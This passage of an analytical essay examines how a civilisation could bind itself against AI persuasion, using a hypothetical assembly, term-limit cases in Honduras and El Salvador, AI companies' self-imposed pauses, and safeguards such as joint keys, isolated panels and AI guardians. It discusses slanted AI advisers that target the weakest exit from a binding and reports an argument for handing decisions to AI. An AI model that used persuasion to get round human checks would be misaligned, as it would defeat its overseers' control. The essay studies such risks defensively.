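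Requiring that a legitimate change not bypass a person's reasoning would rule out drugs and brainwashing, but not an adviser that selects only the true facts that favour one side. It would also allow much of the persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the AI changed minds largely by offering people claims to think about. The requirement would exclude some moral learning, too. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who lies to slave hunters to protect the runaway Jim while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck is right to protect Jim, but he does so out of sympathy and against his own reasoning.

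Independent arrival at the same conclusion is the hardest sign to fake, because a single slanted adviser can't explain why people with other advisers agree. In the earlier numerical example, an adviser convinced members of a good programme 90% of the time and members of a bad one 60% of the time, so a programme whose members were convinced was only 60% likely to be good. If three assemblies with unrelated advisers were all convinced, the probability would rise to 0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.216), or about 77%, just above the 75% they needed. If the advisers shared a slant that moved all three assemblies together, the probability would stay at 60%. If each adviser could convince people of anything, the probability would never rise above the original 50%, because agreement would depend only on what the advisers wanted.

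Independent agreement can also come late. Early abolitionists were right when hardly anyone agreed with them. The British Parliament and Congress later abolished their slave trades in the same month, but these decisions were not fully independent, because campaigners in the two countries had exchanged arguments for decades. A guardian could reasonably treat independent agreement as grounds for allowing a change, but it would be a mistake to treat its absence as proof that members had been misled.

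### Exploring without getting trapped

These signs all apply only after someone has considered a new view. That is too late if the view is a trap, meaning a bad value system that captures most people who consider it. Eric Neyman, who wrote the Alignment Research Center memo on traps, set two competing goals. The first is that within a billion years, most people should have considered a value system at least half as good as the one that perfect reflection would give them. The second is that fewer than half of these people should have considered a trap.

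Whether both goals are achievable depends on how common traps are. Suppose people consider value systems at random, and one in 100 is good while one in 1,000 is a trap. After each person has considered 69, about half will have met a good one and about 7% will have met a trap. If traps are as common as good value systems, about half will have met a trap too, and that share grows as people explore further. AI that designs ideas to spread could make traps much more common.

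Neyman thinks that good exploration requires something like a duty to listen, which the gag rule plainly violated. One way to limit that duty is to listen only to value systems that themselves favour further listening. This would make people suspicious of any view that needs an amendment like Corwin's to protect it. But a value system that traps people could still pass this test by favouring endless listening, as long as it was to the same adviser.

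Neyman also considers letting different groups reflect in different ways and then trade. If one way in ten led to good values and the rest to traps, the successful groups might still get most of what they wanted by trading with the others. For example, a trapped group might care only about its own region and let the others decide what happens elsewhere. Another idea borrows from cryptography, where one person can prove a claim to another without revealing the underlying information. Before looking at a value system, people might demand proof that it has some feature they all want. They would first have to agree on the feature and define it precisely, which is hard for anything as vague as fairness.

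A less ambitious answer is to bind only actions. Trapped members will still want the bad thing when the binding ends, so the protection lasts only if other people have stayed out of the trap and still have a say.

### The case against keeping present values

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog argued that present values are the greater danger. Nearly every past society committed what we now regard as atrocities, so it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. One of the essay's examples is wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings. People ignore their suffering mostly because they have never thought about it, and this was also true of the assembly's members at their first session.

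Bentham's Bulldog also argues that, over long periods, values either stay fixed or drift. Fixing today's values would be like letting the ancient Egyptians choose ours. If values drift without careful reflection, the ones best at spreading will prevail, whether or not they are good. Refusing to be guided by AI therefore doesn't protect people from something like Neyman's traps. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that people should eventually hand most important decisions to AI systems that reflect on ethics and revise their views. The systems would first have to show that they had no hidden aims, were good at philosophy, held stable but revisable values, were far more intelligent than people, and had done well with less important decisions.

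These conditions are demanding, but persuasion could undermine the way people check whether they are met. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI has become better than the best humans at philosophy. A superhuman persuader would probably impress philosophers whether or not its conclusions were true.

It is also unclear why advice would not be enough. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore good advice about wild animals, just as many who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But 150 members of the assembly did not ignore the advice, and if AI is as persuasive as the experiments suggest, people may follow its moral advice too readily. The finding that most of the effect of a single conversation about policy fades within months gives some support to the pessimism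 about advice, since lasting reform needs lasting conviction. The chess comparison, however, assumes that the AI is the better judge, which is in dispute, and people who disagree about predators have no agreed result to check, as they would in chess.

The essay recommends that an early handover be reversible through a legal process such as a constitutional convention. That would let people correct some mistakes, but AI systems that favoured the wildlife programme could re-engineer the predators long before a convention met. Even people who accept the case for a handover would therefore have reason to keep a binding on irreversible acts.

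## How persuasion moves to the decision to unbind or reinterpret

A binding on irreversible acts leaves people free to argue about whether it still applies. Under the four-fifths rule, the 150 members who want the wildlife programme are ten votes short. They, or the adviser that convinced them, could spend another year trying to win over ten of the other 50. They could also argue that the rule is unfair, that it never covered this programme, that its conditions are now met, or that the court enforcing it is biased. Members and officials could accept any of these claims without changing their minds about predators.

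### Four exits

Suppose the assembly's charter requires 160 of 200 votes for anything irreversible until trials on a few islands have succeeded, and a bare majority after that. One official certifies the trials, and a court of five judges blocks any programme that breaks the rule. The members forgot to set a rule for changing the charter or the court, so a bare majority can change either.

| Route to the programme | Who has to agree | What they have to believe |
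|---|---|---|
| Meet the threshold | 160 of 200 members | The programme is right |
| Change the rule for changing rules | 101 of 200 members | Four fifths is too much to ask |
| Reinterpret the text | 3 of 5 judges | "Irreversible" does not cover this programme |
| Declare the release condition met | 1 official | The island trials succeeded |
| Replace the guardian | 101 of 200 members | The judges are biased or out of touch |

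The programme's supporters already have 49 votes more than they need to rewrite the charter or dismiss the judges. The drafters could easily have prevented this by requiring 160 votes for those steps too. They could not have blocked the other two ways around the rule in the same way, because people still have to interpret it and judge the trials.

A smaller group is not always easier to persuade. The next table assumes that the 50 remaining opponents, the five judges and the official all initially oppose the programme's supporters, and that each person has the same independent chance of giving way.

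| Chance that each person gives way | At least 10 of 50 members | At least 3 of 5 judges | 1 official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 48% | over 99.9% | 46% | 48% |

The court resists persuasion less well than the members only when persuasion is weak. If an adviser could win over 48% of opponents, as AI did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the members would almost certainly yield, while the court would resist slightly more often than not. The single official is clearly the weakest unless persuasion is very strong. A drafter who gave the certification to one trusted scientist would undo most of the protection the high threshold was meant to provide.

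### Waldron's objection and two replies

Ulysses' crew had almost nothing to interpret, but Waldron argues that judges must interpret constitutional principles, because these are abstract and people disagree about what they require. A court that applies such a principle therefore uses its own judgement, and the people who wrote the principle have handed the decision to someone else. As Kis reports the objection, the crew act as if they were parts of Ulysses' own body, but a court cannot be an organ of the legislature in that sense.

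Kis grants the difference but thinks the objection would also count against elected representatives, who vote according to their own judgement, even though Waldron regards a parliament as a form of self-government. Kis explains this by separating whether an order is binding from whether people give it beforehand. Voters would lose the benefit of their representatives' judgement if they gave them binding orders beforehand, but they can remove the representatives afterwards. Parliament can likewise correct a court by amending the constitution, or by passing a revised law and making the judges consider the question again. Kis thinks overruling judges should be quite difficult, but possible for a broad, lasting coalition.

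This is a good answer to the charge that judges rule over the people. It helps less against persuasion, because the people who correct the judges afterwards may be the ones the adviser has persuaded. If 101 members can overrule the court, the 150 can have their programme. If nobody can overrule it, Waldron is right that the decision now belongs to the judges. Requiring 160 votes to overrule it would avoid both results, but the court would then protect the assembly no better than the original threshold did.

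In her doctoral dissertation *Ulysses Rebound*, the philosopher Christina Rothwell (2025) answers Waldron more directly. Waldron discusses a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. The drinker no longer fully controls the arrangement, because it depends on the friend's judgement later in the evening. Rothwell replies that losing control is the purpose of giving the keys away. Waldron also imagines that the drinker's child falls ill at a party where everyone else is drunk or has no licence. Rothwell sees this as an unfortunate case that the drinker should perhaps have considered beforehand. He asked the friend to keep the keys, not to make the best moral decision in every circumstance.

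Rothwell also treats the condition for release as part of the binding. On this view, the possibility of amendment doesn't show that a constitution fails to bind, because following the agreed amendment procedure undoes a commitment without breaking it. A constitution cannot physically stop anyone, but a government that claims to follow it and then ignores it breaks its commitment and gives citizens and other countries a reason to distrust that government.

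Rothwell is right about the car keys, because "don't let me drive tonight" is almost as plain as Ulysses' order. Rothwell's reply is weaker where the order is vague, and it assumes the friend is still the same friend at midnight. In a passage Rothwell quotes, Jon Elster pointed out that a society usually has nothing outside itself to entrust with its will. Its guardians are its own citizens, whom its politicians can usually find a way to replace.

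### Honduras: judges against the text they guarded

Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single four-year term. Article 374 made the limit unamendable, and a president who tried to change it would lose office and be barred for ten years. The legal scholar David Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, describes the role of these clauses in the 2009 coup. President Manuel Zelaya wanted a vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said his real aim was a second term, which he never admitted. On 28 June, soldiers flew him to Costa Rica. Congress then declared that he had forfeited his office, although it had no power to remove a president.

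In late 2012 Congress, again without the power to do so, replaced four of the five judges on the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber after they voted to strike down a law on purging the police. An ex-president and fifteen legislators from the governing National Party later challenged the ban on re-election, and the chamber set it aside on 22 April 2015. The vote was 5–0 until one judge, Elmer Lizardo, reversed his vote, according to Fox News' *Almost 6 years after coup, Honduras high court voids ban*.

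The judges held that the ban violated human rights such as voters' freedom of choice and freedom of speech. They also argued that it might once have served a purpose but was no longer needed, and that it might have contributed to the crisis of 2009. In effect, they declared a release condition met, though the drafters had set none. Landau finds it hard to believe that the ban had become obsolete, since it had been central to a coup only six years earlier. In *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, Landau and Sheppard (2015) add that the rule now obstructed the same political forces that had removed Zelaya over it.

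Courts elsewhere have protected a constitution's original commitments by striking down amendments. The Honduran ruling instead removed an original commitment. Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019) emphasise in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution* that the ban belonged to the original text. The power to defend a binding against later changes had become a power to remove it. Nobody had to persuade two thirds of Congress or a majority of voters, because five people made the decision, most of whom owed their posts to Congress.

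### El Salvador: a higher threshold that made change easier

El Salvador's 1983 constitution banned consecutive presidential terms in six provisions, one of which forbade amending the rules on presidential alternation. *From Term Limits to No Limits* (2025), by the lawyer Daniel Olmedo, traces how politicians and judges dismantled the ban in a little over four years.

| Date | Step | Who decided |
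|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2021 | Replaced every judge on the constitutional chamber | The legislature |
| 3 September 2021 | Ruled that the ban covered only the previous president, not the sitting one | The new judges |
| 29 April 2024 | First vote to let a single legislature amend the constitution | The outgoing legislature, with 66 votes |
| 29 January 2025 | Ratified that change | The next legislature, 57 to 3 |
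| 31 July 2025 | Abolished presidential term limits | The same legislature, 57 to 3 |

The 2021 ruling let President Nayib Bukele win a second term in 2024. The next obstacle was the rule for amending the constitution, which required a simple majority in one legislature and then two thirds of the next, or 40 of 60 deputies. According to El Salvador Now's *El Salvador Congress Ratifies Reform for Fast-Track Changes to Constitution* (2025), the new version also lets a single legislature pass an amendment with three quarters of its votes, or 45 deputies. Bukele's party said this made the article more rigid. The threshold did rise by five votes, but the party held about 90% of the seats, so it could easily meet the higher threshold and no longer had to wait for the next legislature.

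The old rule required two legislatures to approve a change, so that voters would have a say between the two votes. The constitutional chamber had held in 2017 that the first vote should come at least six months before the end of a legislature. But the outgoing deputies voted in their last session, after the country had elected their successors, so two legislatures approved the change with no election between the votes. Gressier (2025) adds in *With a Stroke of the Pen, Bukele Rewrites Constitution to Allow Changes*, an El Faro article, that the party had not mentioned the plan during the campaign. About a thousand people marched against it after the first vote. The ratification drew less attention because many people were protesting about mining at the time. A change in procedure may be easier to pass than the change it is meant to allow, because it seems technical and fewer people notice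 it.

The revised amendment rule still forbade changes to the provisions on re-election, but the legislature changed them anyway in three hours and 47 minutes, and no independent court remained to object. In Rothwell's terms, the deputies undid the two-legislature rule, at least in form, and broke the unamendable clause. The penalty that Rothwell expects for breaking a commitment seems to have been small. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights expressed concern, but Olmedo cites media reports that the United States supported the decision and the European Union merely took note.

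These events are better evidence about exits from a binding rule than about persuasion. The deputies belonged to a disciplined party, and a former member told El Faro that its legislators often saw a bill only on the day of the vote, so Bukele's allies probably had to convince far fewer than 57 people that the change was a good idea. Public opinion is also hard to read, because about 67% of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in the president, but 58% thought that criticising him could bring them trouble. Similarly, if an assembly's members trusted one AI adviser, or a few colleagues who relied on it, many votes could reflect very few independent judgements.

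### Whether an amendment rule can amend itself

According to Gressier, constitutional experts think that El Salvador's amendment rule could not lawfully be used to amend itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued on logical grounds for a similar conclusion. Suppose a constitution's highest rule is that an amendment is valid only if three quarters of the states ratify it, and the states use this rule to replace it with one that requires two thirds. The new rule gets its authority from the old one, yet contradicts it about what makes an amendment valid. Ross thought that no valid inference could lead from a rule to something incompatible with it. He also objected to the self-reference. As Clark summarises it in *Self-Amendment Paradox*, an article that sets conditions for amending the constitution partly refers to itself, and Ross held that this makes it meaningless to that extent.

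Ross allowed for countries to change their amendment rules by supposing that an unwritten norm, which nobody can amend, stands above the written rule. This norm requires people to obey the existing authority until that authority appoints a successor.

The philosopher Peter Suber's simpler answer is that legal rules are valid because people and officials accept them, whether or not anyone can deduce them from earlier rules without contradiction. Legislatures have changed amendment rules many times, and American courts have never struck down such a change as paradoxical. Suber's view fits this history better, but it is less comforting for anyone who wants a permanent binding. If acceptance makes a rule valid, enough acceptance can repeal any rule, and an adviser that can change what people accept can bring about that repeal.

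Drafters can still make the lawful route harder. If a charter forbids changing rule R but doesn't protect that prohibition, a majority can repeal the prohibition first and then change R. Double entrenchment prevents this by protecting the prohibition as well. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives the model wording "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". Instead of an absolute ban, the assembly would only need to require a four-fifths vote to change the four-fifths rule itself, which would leave the 150 members ten votes short again.

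Double entrenchment blocks only formal amendment. Honduras's Article 374 listed itself among the articles that nobody could amend, but the judges set the ban aside without amending anything. Germany's unamendable clause also depends on the country's judges. Blocking lawful amendment may also push people to replace the whole constitution, as Zelaya's opponents accused him of trying to do.

### Companies that hold their own keys

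AI companies have also bound themselves, usually without an outside guardian. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, listed persuasion among four dangers the company would measure in its models. OpenAI said it would not release a model whose risk in any of the four remained high after safeguards. In April 2025 it took persuasion off the list and said it would handle the danger through other policies, such as limits on using its products in political campaigns. The new version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change publicly and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

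The revision may have been sensible, since a company should be able to update its rules as it learns more about risks. But the people who would gain from a looser rule also decided whether to loosen it. Outsiders could read the new text, but the company did not need their agreement.

Anthropic's waiting rules of November 2026, which Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, have the same structure. The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, a delay it describes as an experiment.

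The 14-day wait is the easiest to check in principle, because a number of days needs no interpretation, though outsiders would need to know when the company began using the model. The pause on releases is the easiest to end, because Anthropic decides how much improvement is enough. If its staff used their own models to evaluate the filters, the restricted system would also influence when the restriction ended.

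Rothwell's argument works better for companies than it does in El Salvador. Customers, employees and regulators can hold a company to what it has announced, and it would probably lose some trust if it broke a precise public promise. Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company could still lobby to change such a law but could not exempt itself from it.

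### How the exits add up

If each of the four exits has a 10% chance of failing over some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

A binding that looks 90% safe at each of its four exits is therefore only about 66% safe overall. If its drafters reduce the risk at three exits to 1% but overlook the fourth, the total risk falls to about 13%, most of it from the overlooked exit. These figures assume that failures are accidental. An adviser that wanted the programme would look for the weakest exit and put all its effort there, raising the risk at that exit above 10%. Strengthening the other three further would then achieve almost nothing.

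Honduras and El Salvador don't fit the assumption of independence. In both countries politicians first replaced judges, and the new judges then removed or reinterpreted the ban. If failures tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than 34%, and it would be 10% if all four always happened together. But a single failure then opens the other exits. The appointment and dismissal of the guardian therefore deserve the strongest protection, since a new guardian can also reinterpret the text and declare its conditions met.

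The assembly still has reason to bind itself despite these numbers. The Honduran ban lasted 33 years. In El Salvador, opponents of the ban had to take several public steps, and an independent court might have stopped any of them. A binding that forces people to argue openly about procedure gives others time to notice, if they are watching procedure as well as the original question.

### Precise rules and broad principles

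The wording of a binding affects how easily someone can reinterpret it. Rothwell argues that a constitution should be as precise as possible, because people can't tell whether officials have broken a rule if the rule is unclear. An undefined right to "liberty" leaves most of what it protects open to interpretation. But Rothwell recognises that very specific rules soon become outdated.

The Latin American cases complicate the choice between exact rules and broad principles. El Salvador's provisions were fairly exact, down to a phrase forbidding a president to stay "even for one more day", and the new judges still found a way round them. The exact wording made the judges' reading look strained and let critics explain what was wrong with it, but it did not stop the judges. In Colombia, judges had no exact rule that made two terms acceptable and three unacceptable, but they used a broad principle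 to protect term limits. ConstitutionNet's *Term Limits Manipulation across Latin America* describes how the Constitutional Court allowed an amendment that let President Álvaro Uribe serve a second term. In 2010 it blocked a referendum on a third, partly because that would have replaced the constitution instead of amending it.

An independent guardian can therefore apply a broad principle well, while a captured one can evade even a precise rule. Persuasion is an intermediate case, in which the guardian is honest but has heard the adviser's arguments. Precise wording probably helps most in this case, because a guardian who has come to favour the programme will still find it hard to read a prohibition as permission. Given a principle such as "respect wild nature", the same guardian could sincerely conclude that relieving the animals' suffering is the best way to respect it.

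Precise wording has a drawback for the assembly too. A ban on altering predators' genes would not cover a drug in their water that permanently removed their urge to hunt. A ban on "anything irreversible" would cover the drug but might also stop vets from wiping out a parasite. The members could list the acts they have in mind and add that any doubtful case counts as covered until 160 of them decide otherwise. The programme could then no longer go ahead through a loophole, but some harmless projects would have to wait for a vote.

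They could also test the guardian's interpretation before anyone consults the adviser. The judges would rule on, say, 20 invented cases, including the drug and the parasite, and publish their answers. Departing from an answer later would require all five judges to agree and explain what had changed. If each judge had a 10% chance of being persuaded, the chance of persuading all five would be 1 in 100,000 instead of nearly 1 in 100, as long as they did not all rely on the same adviser.

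## Who may lift the binding, and on what conditions

Requiring all five judges to agree protects a mistaken binding as much as a good one. If somebody has the power to lift the ban on re-engineering wild species, the adviser can try to persuade that person to use it, but if nobody does, the ban will stay even after everyone knows it was wrong. Jon Elster saw the same problem in constitutions, in a passage that Rothwell quotes. One that people cannot amend may turn into a suicide pact, but one that they can amend may no longer work as "a suicide prevention device".

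Those who might hold the power to lift the binding differ in how much the adviser can influence them, how well they can judge, what right they have to decide, and who might gain control over them.

| Who may lift the ban | Exposure to the adviser | Competence | Legitimacy | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The members, after a period without AI advice | High, though it may fade | They know the case best | Strong, since they made the ban | The adviser has already had a year with them |
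| A body kept away from the adviser | Low, if the separation holds | It knows little about the subject | Depends on who chose it | Whoever selects or briefs it |
| A court | Moderate | Good on procedure, no better than others on animals | Disputed | Whoever appoints the judges |
| A later generation | Possibly the highest | It knows the most about consequences | Strong, since it lives under the ban | Whoever educated it |
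| An AI guardian | It may share the adviser's training | Possibly very high | Weak, unless people can overrule it | Its developer, or a good argument |
| A fixed expiry date | None | None | Needs nobody's judgement | Whoever can block renewal |

After a break, the members are in a similar position to Dutch patients, who can withdraw a directive once they have recovered. But nobody can confirm that persuasion has worn off in the way a doctor can confirm a recovery.

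### How an isolated body could judge reasons it has not heard

Ulysses' crew only had to see whether the ship was past the island. An isolated body could safely decide questions like this, such as whether ten months have passed or whether an animal population has recovered. But to decide whether the suffering of young animals justifies the programme, it would have to hear the reasons, and it would then no longer be fully isolated.

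*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a partial solution for institutions run by AI. They could give each fresh copy of their original judge a different summary of the case, with the arguments in a different order. A verdict that depended on the order would be suspect. Less-informed copies could also question a better-informed one and object if its reasoning violated a rule they wanted kept without exception.

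An assembly cannot copy people, but it could divide 90 isolated citizens into three panels and vary what each panel hears first. With 30 people per panel, two panels would have to differ by about 25 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the comparison would detect only large effects. A strict limit on length would probably help more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to keep to their pace and length.

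The drawback is that a short summary may leave out what mattered. Members who spent a year learning about wild animals might be right and still fail to convince people who have spent only a week on the subject. So an isolated body will tend to refuse good changes as well as bad ones, and its approval is stronger evidence that the case for a change is sound than its refusal is that the case is mistaken.

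### Binding other people

Who may lift a binding matters partly because the people it binds often did not make it. Elster came to doubt his own comparison between Ulysses and constitutions after the historian Jens Arup Seip remarked that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster calls this extreme but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. In 1791, for example, the French constituent assembly forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature. The king, who had threatened the assembly with soldiers two years earlier, had no part in making the rule. A majority can also bind its rivals. If 51% of a constituent assembly support property rights but expect to lose their majority, they can require a 67% vote to remove those rights.

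Elster finds real cases of self-binding, such as the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which gave a court the power to strike down parliament's laws. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2009), he concludes that each description captures part of what happens but neither is adequate alone.

The wildlife ban is mixed in the same way. At the first session, 190 members bound themselves, but they also bound the ten who already supported the programme and everyone who would join later. The assembly could guard against Elster's 51% by requiring as many votes to create a binding as to lift it. The 190 would meet that requirement, but people who were not at the session would still have had no vote.

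Finding someone to enforce the binding is a further problem. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* points out that Ulysses was already a captain with obedient sailors when he gave his order. A people has no such authority before it has a constitution. The assembly's guardian will likewise need a reason to obey the first session instead of the members now in front of it.

Rothwell thinks that people can have real commitments they never chose, and that critics ask too much when they insist on choice. Her view may explain how a constitution can commit later generations, but it does not show that they ought to accept its terms.

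### Rule by the dead

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that later generations need not be bound by the laws of earlier ones. His premise was that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", a usufruct being a right to use property without using it up. According to the mortality table he used, half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after about 19 years, because most of those who could have agreed to it are dead by then.

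In *The Rights of Man*, Paine attacked the English Parliament of 1688 for submitting its descendants to the crown "for ever", which he called "governing beyond the grave". He accepted old laws that could still be repealed, because people who choose not to repeal a law are consenting to it. A clause that forbids repeal makes such consent impossible.

Jefferson thought even a power of repeal was not enough, because unequal representation, factions and bribery can prevent a majority from using it. The four-fifths rule can also stop a majority. If 150 of 200 members want to lift the ban, they fall short of the required 160, so the ban's survival does not show that they consent to it.

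In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements that the dead paid for, and so may owe something in return. A country might borrow to repel an invasion, and later generations would benefit. He also feared that regular expiry would breed factions, unsettle property and risk leaving the country without a government. He argued that society needs tacit consent because newcomers never expressly agree even to majority rule. If only express consent counted, the majority could not bind them.

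Jefferson's principle supports some bindings on the living. A permanent ban on re-engineering the predators would take a choice away from later generations, but so would re-engineering them. People who have only a right of use should do neither. A civilisation therefore has a better claim to stop itself from destroying its descendants' options than to stop them from using those options. Madison also welcomed the principle as a curb on burdens the living might impose on their successors. However, some generation may eventually use the option, and it will then have decided for everyone who comes after it.

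Longer lives would also change Jefferson's calculation. If everybody lived to 80, half of those over 21 would be dead after 29.5 years instead of 19. If medicine ended ageing, which *AGI and Lock-in* considers possible, the makers of a law might never die and could outvote newcomers indefinitely. People would then need another basis for choosing an expiry date, such as how long it takes to learn whether the law works.

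Waiting for a later generation would not guarantee a fresh judgement either, because people who had learned about animals from the adviser as children might be more thoroughly persuaded than the 150 members.

### Expiry clauses

A ban with a fixed expiry date ends without anyone having to be open to persuasion. But members then have to argue about renewal, and if renewing the ban takes 101 votes, the 150 members who want the programme only have to vote no to let it lapse. An expiry date therefore limits how long a mistake can last, but the ban protects against persuasion only until that date.

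A law can also lapse without anyone deciding that it should. In June 2026, Congress had struggled to renew Section 702, an American surveillance power, and was about to let it expire. McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that intelligence agencies could keep collecting communications until a court's annual authorisation ran out. Drafters of an expiry clause should therefore specify what happens to activities already under way. For the wildlife ban, they could add that nobody may begin an irreversible act merely because the ban has lapsed.

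Scheduled review is a milder alternative. Elster describes how Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 provided for a Council of Censors, elected every seven years, which could propose amendments to a special convention. Poland's constitution of 1791 called for a review every 25 years but was in force for only two years. A review makes people reconsider a binding but leaves it in place if they cannot agree. It suits the assembly better than expiry because a failure to agree would not allow an irreversible programme to go ahead.

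### Joint keys

The assembly could also require several parties to approve a release. Suppose the members after a break, an isolated panel and a court must all agree, and each would approve 10% of bad releases. All three would approve 0.1% of bad releases if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if one persuader reached them all.

Even a small shared influence removes most of the protection. In the next table, each holder still errs 10% of the time, but some of those errors come from a persuader who wins over all three at once.

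| Chance that one persuader wins over all three | Chance that all three wrongly approve |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

A real system of joint keys failed in this way in February 2025, when thieves stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve each transfer. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes how the attackers altered the web page the signers relied on, so that a malicious transaction looked routine. The signers approved it without checking the full details on their separate hardware devices. Keyholders in the assembly would have the same weakness if they all read the same AI-written briefing.

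Using AI models from different companies as keyholders might not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If wrong approvals were as strongly correlated, two models that each erred 10% of the time would err together about 8% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Forecasting errors are not the same as giving in to persuasion, so this is only a rough guide.

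Newer models may not be more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

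Each extra key also makes a good release less likely to be approved. If each holder wrongly refuses a good release 10% of the time and wrongly approves a bad one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will approve a good release only 73% of the time. Requiring any two of the three raises this to 97%, but also raises the chance of approving a bad release from 0.1% to 2.8%. If a programme is equally likely to be good or bad, and releasing a good one gains 1 while releasing a bad one loses 3, the expected value is 0.44 under the two-key rule and 0.36 under the three-key rule. At these odds, requiring all three is better only if a bad programme would do more than nine times as much harm as a good one would do good.

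### Whether an AI could hold the key

If its developers had given it the right aims, an AI guardian could enforce the terms of a binding for a very long time without forgetting them or wanting power for itself. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that groups with different values could design such a guardian together to enforce a compromise. Supporters and opponents of the programme might both trust this guardian more than a court that the other side could fill with its own appointees.

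But members who cannot tell whether their adviser is slanted will have the same difficulty with the guardian. Developers use similar, imperfect methods to shape both, and the two might even be the same model.

An AI guardian may also be persuadable. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of AI models debate moral dilemmas and questions about safety for ten rounds. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. Both models' choices of action shifted in about 40% of cases. These models are now old, and a change of mind in a debate may be a response to good reasons. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an AI guardian would be immune to persuasion.

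The assembly could restart the guardian from a saved copy after each case, so that earlier conversations had no lasting effect on it. The fresh copy would still have to read the next petition, and that alone might persuade it. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution could keep its AI systems away from any ideas that might change their values, and in the extreme case halt progress in philosophy. That would protect the guardian from persuasion, but members could then never show it that the ban was a mistake.

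An AI is therefore better suited to a narrow job, such as checking dates and signatures or whether anyone has altered a text. People can verify the results without trusting the AI's moral judgement. People should keep the power to lift the ban and should also be able to replace the AI.

### One procedure from petition to decision

The assembly could combine several of these holders in one procedure. Members would adopt it at the first session with at least 160 votes, and anyone changing it later would have to follow the same steps.

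To begin lifting the binding, 60 of the 200 members must file a petition stating exactly what they want to do, why, and which results would show that they were wrong. They can't change the wording afterward, and nobody may file another petition on the subject for three years, so supporters can't revise their case whenever critics answer it. An adviser could easily persuade 60 members, so the petition only opens an inquiry.

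Opponents then have three months and a paid staff to write a reply of the same length. Biologists whom both sides accept check the factual claims, and the assembly publishes the adviser's instructions. The petitioners must show that the programme could work and that scientists can contain a trial. This step guards against false or selective evidence. It cannot settle whether people ought to stop predators from killing, and the biologists may rely on AI systems with the same slant as the adviser.

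For the next ten months, members take no AI advice about wild animals. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up found that most of the effect of a single conversation faded over roughly that time. The members then vote, and the petition needs support from at least 101 of them. This bare majority is enough because they no longer decide alone. The break protects against influence that fades, but not against members who cheat or lasting changes in their views from a year of advice.

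Three panels of 30 citizens now hear the case separately. The organisers draw the members by lot from people who have not discussed the subject with an AI, and vary the order in which the panels receive the petition and the reply. Panel members can question both sides in person. Two of the three panels must approve, and a court checks only whether everyone followed the rules. The panels protect against persuasion that has reached the assembly but not the wider public. If the adviser's views have already spread through the country, the panels will share them. The panels may also reject a good case because they have had too little time to understand it.

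If the panels approve, the ban lifts on one remote island for five years and then returns automatically. Scientists keep an unaltered population of the same predators elsewhere. A trial can expose practical mistakes, such as prey multiplying until they starve, but it may miss harms that take decades or appear only on a continent, and it can't settle how much a peaceful island is worth. Altered animals might also escape.

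The members take another ten-month break before the trial ends and then vote again. Three new panels compare the results with the signs of failure listed in the original petition, and two must again approve. If each panel errs independently 10% of the time, fewer than 1 in 1,000 bad programmes get past both sets of panels, and about 94% of good ones do. If the same persuader reaches all the panels, the second set adds almost no protection.

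Even then, approval covers one region at a time. Either the members or any one panel can halt the next region for a year, and scientists keep unaltered predators so that people can restore them. This makes stopping easier than continuing. But people the adviser has persuaded might see no reason to restore anything.

With three months for each set of panels, the whole procedure takes about six and a half years. A good programme would lose about 7% of its benefits to this delay if they were spread evenly over a century, but about two thirds if they were available for only ten years.

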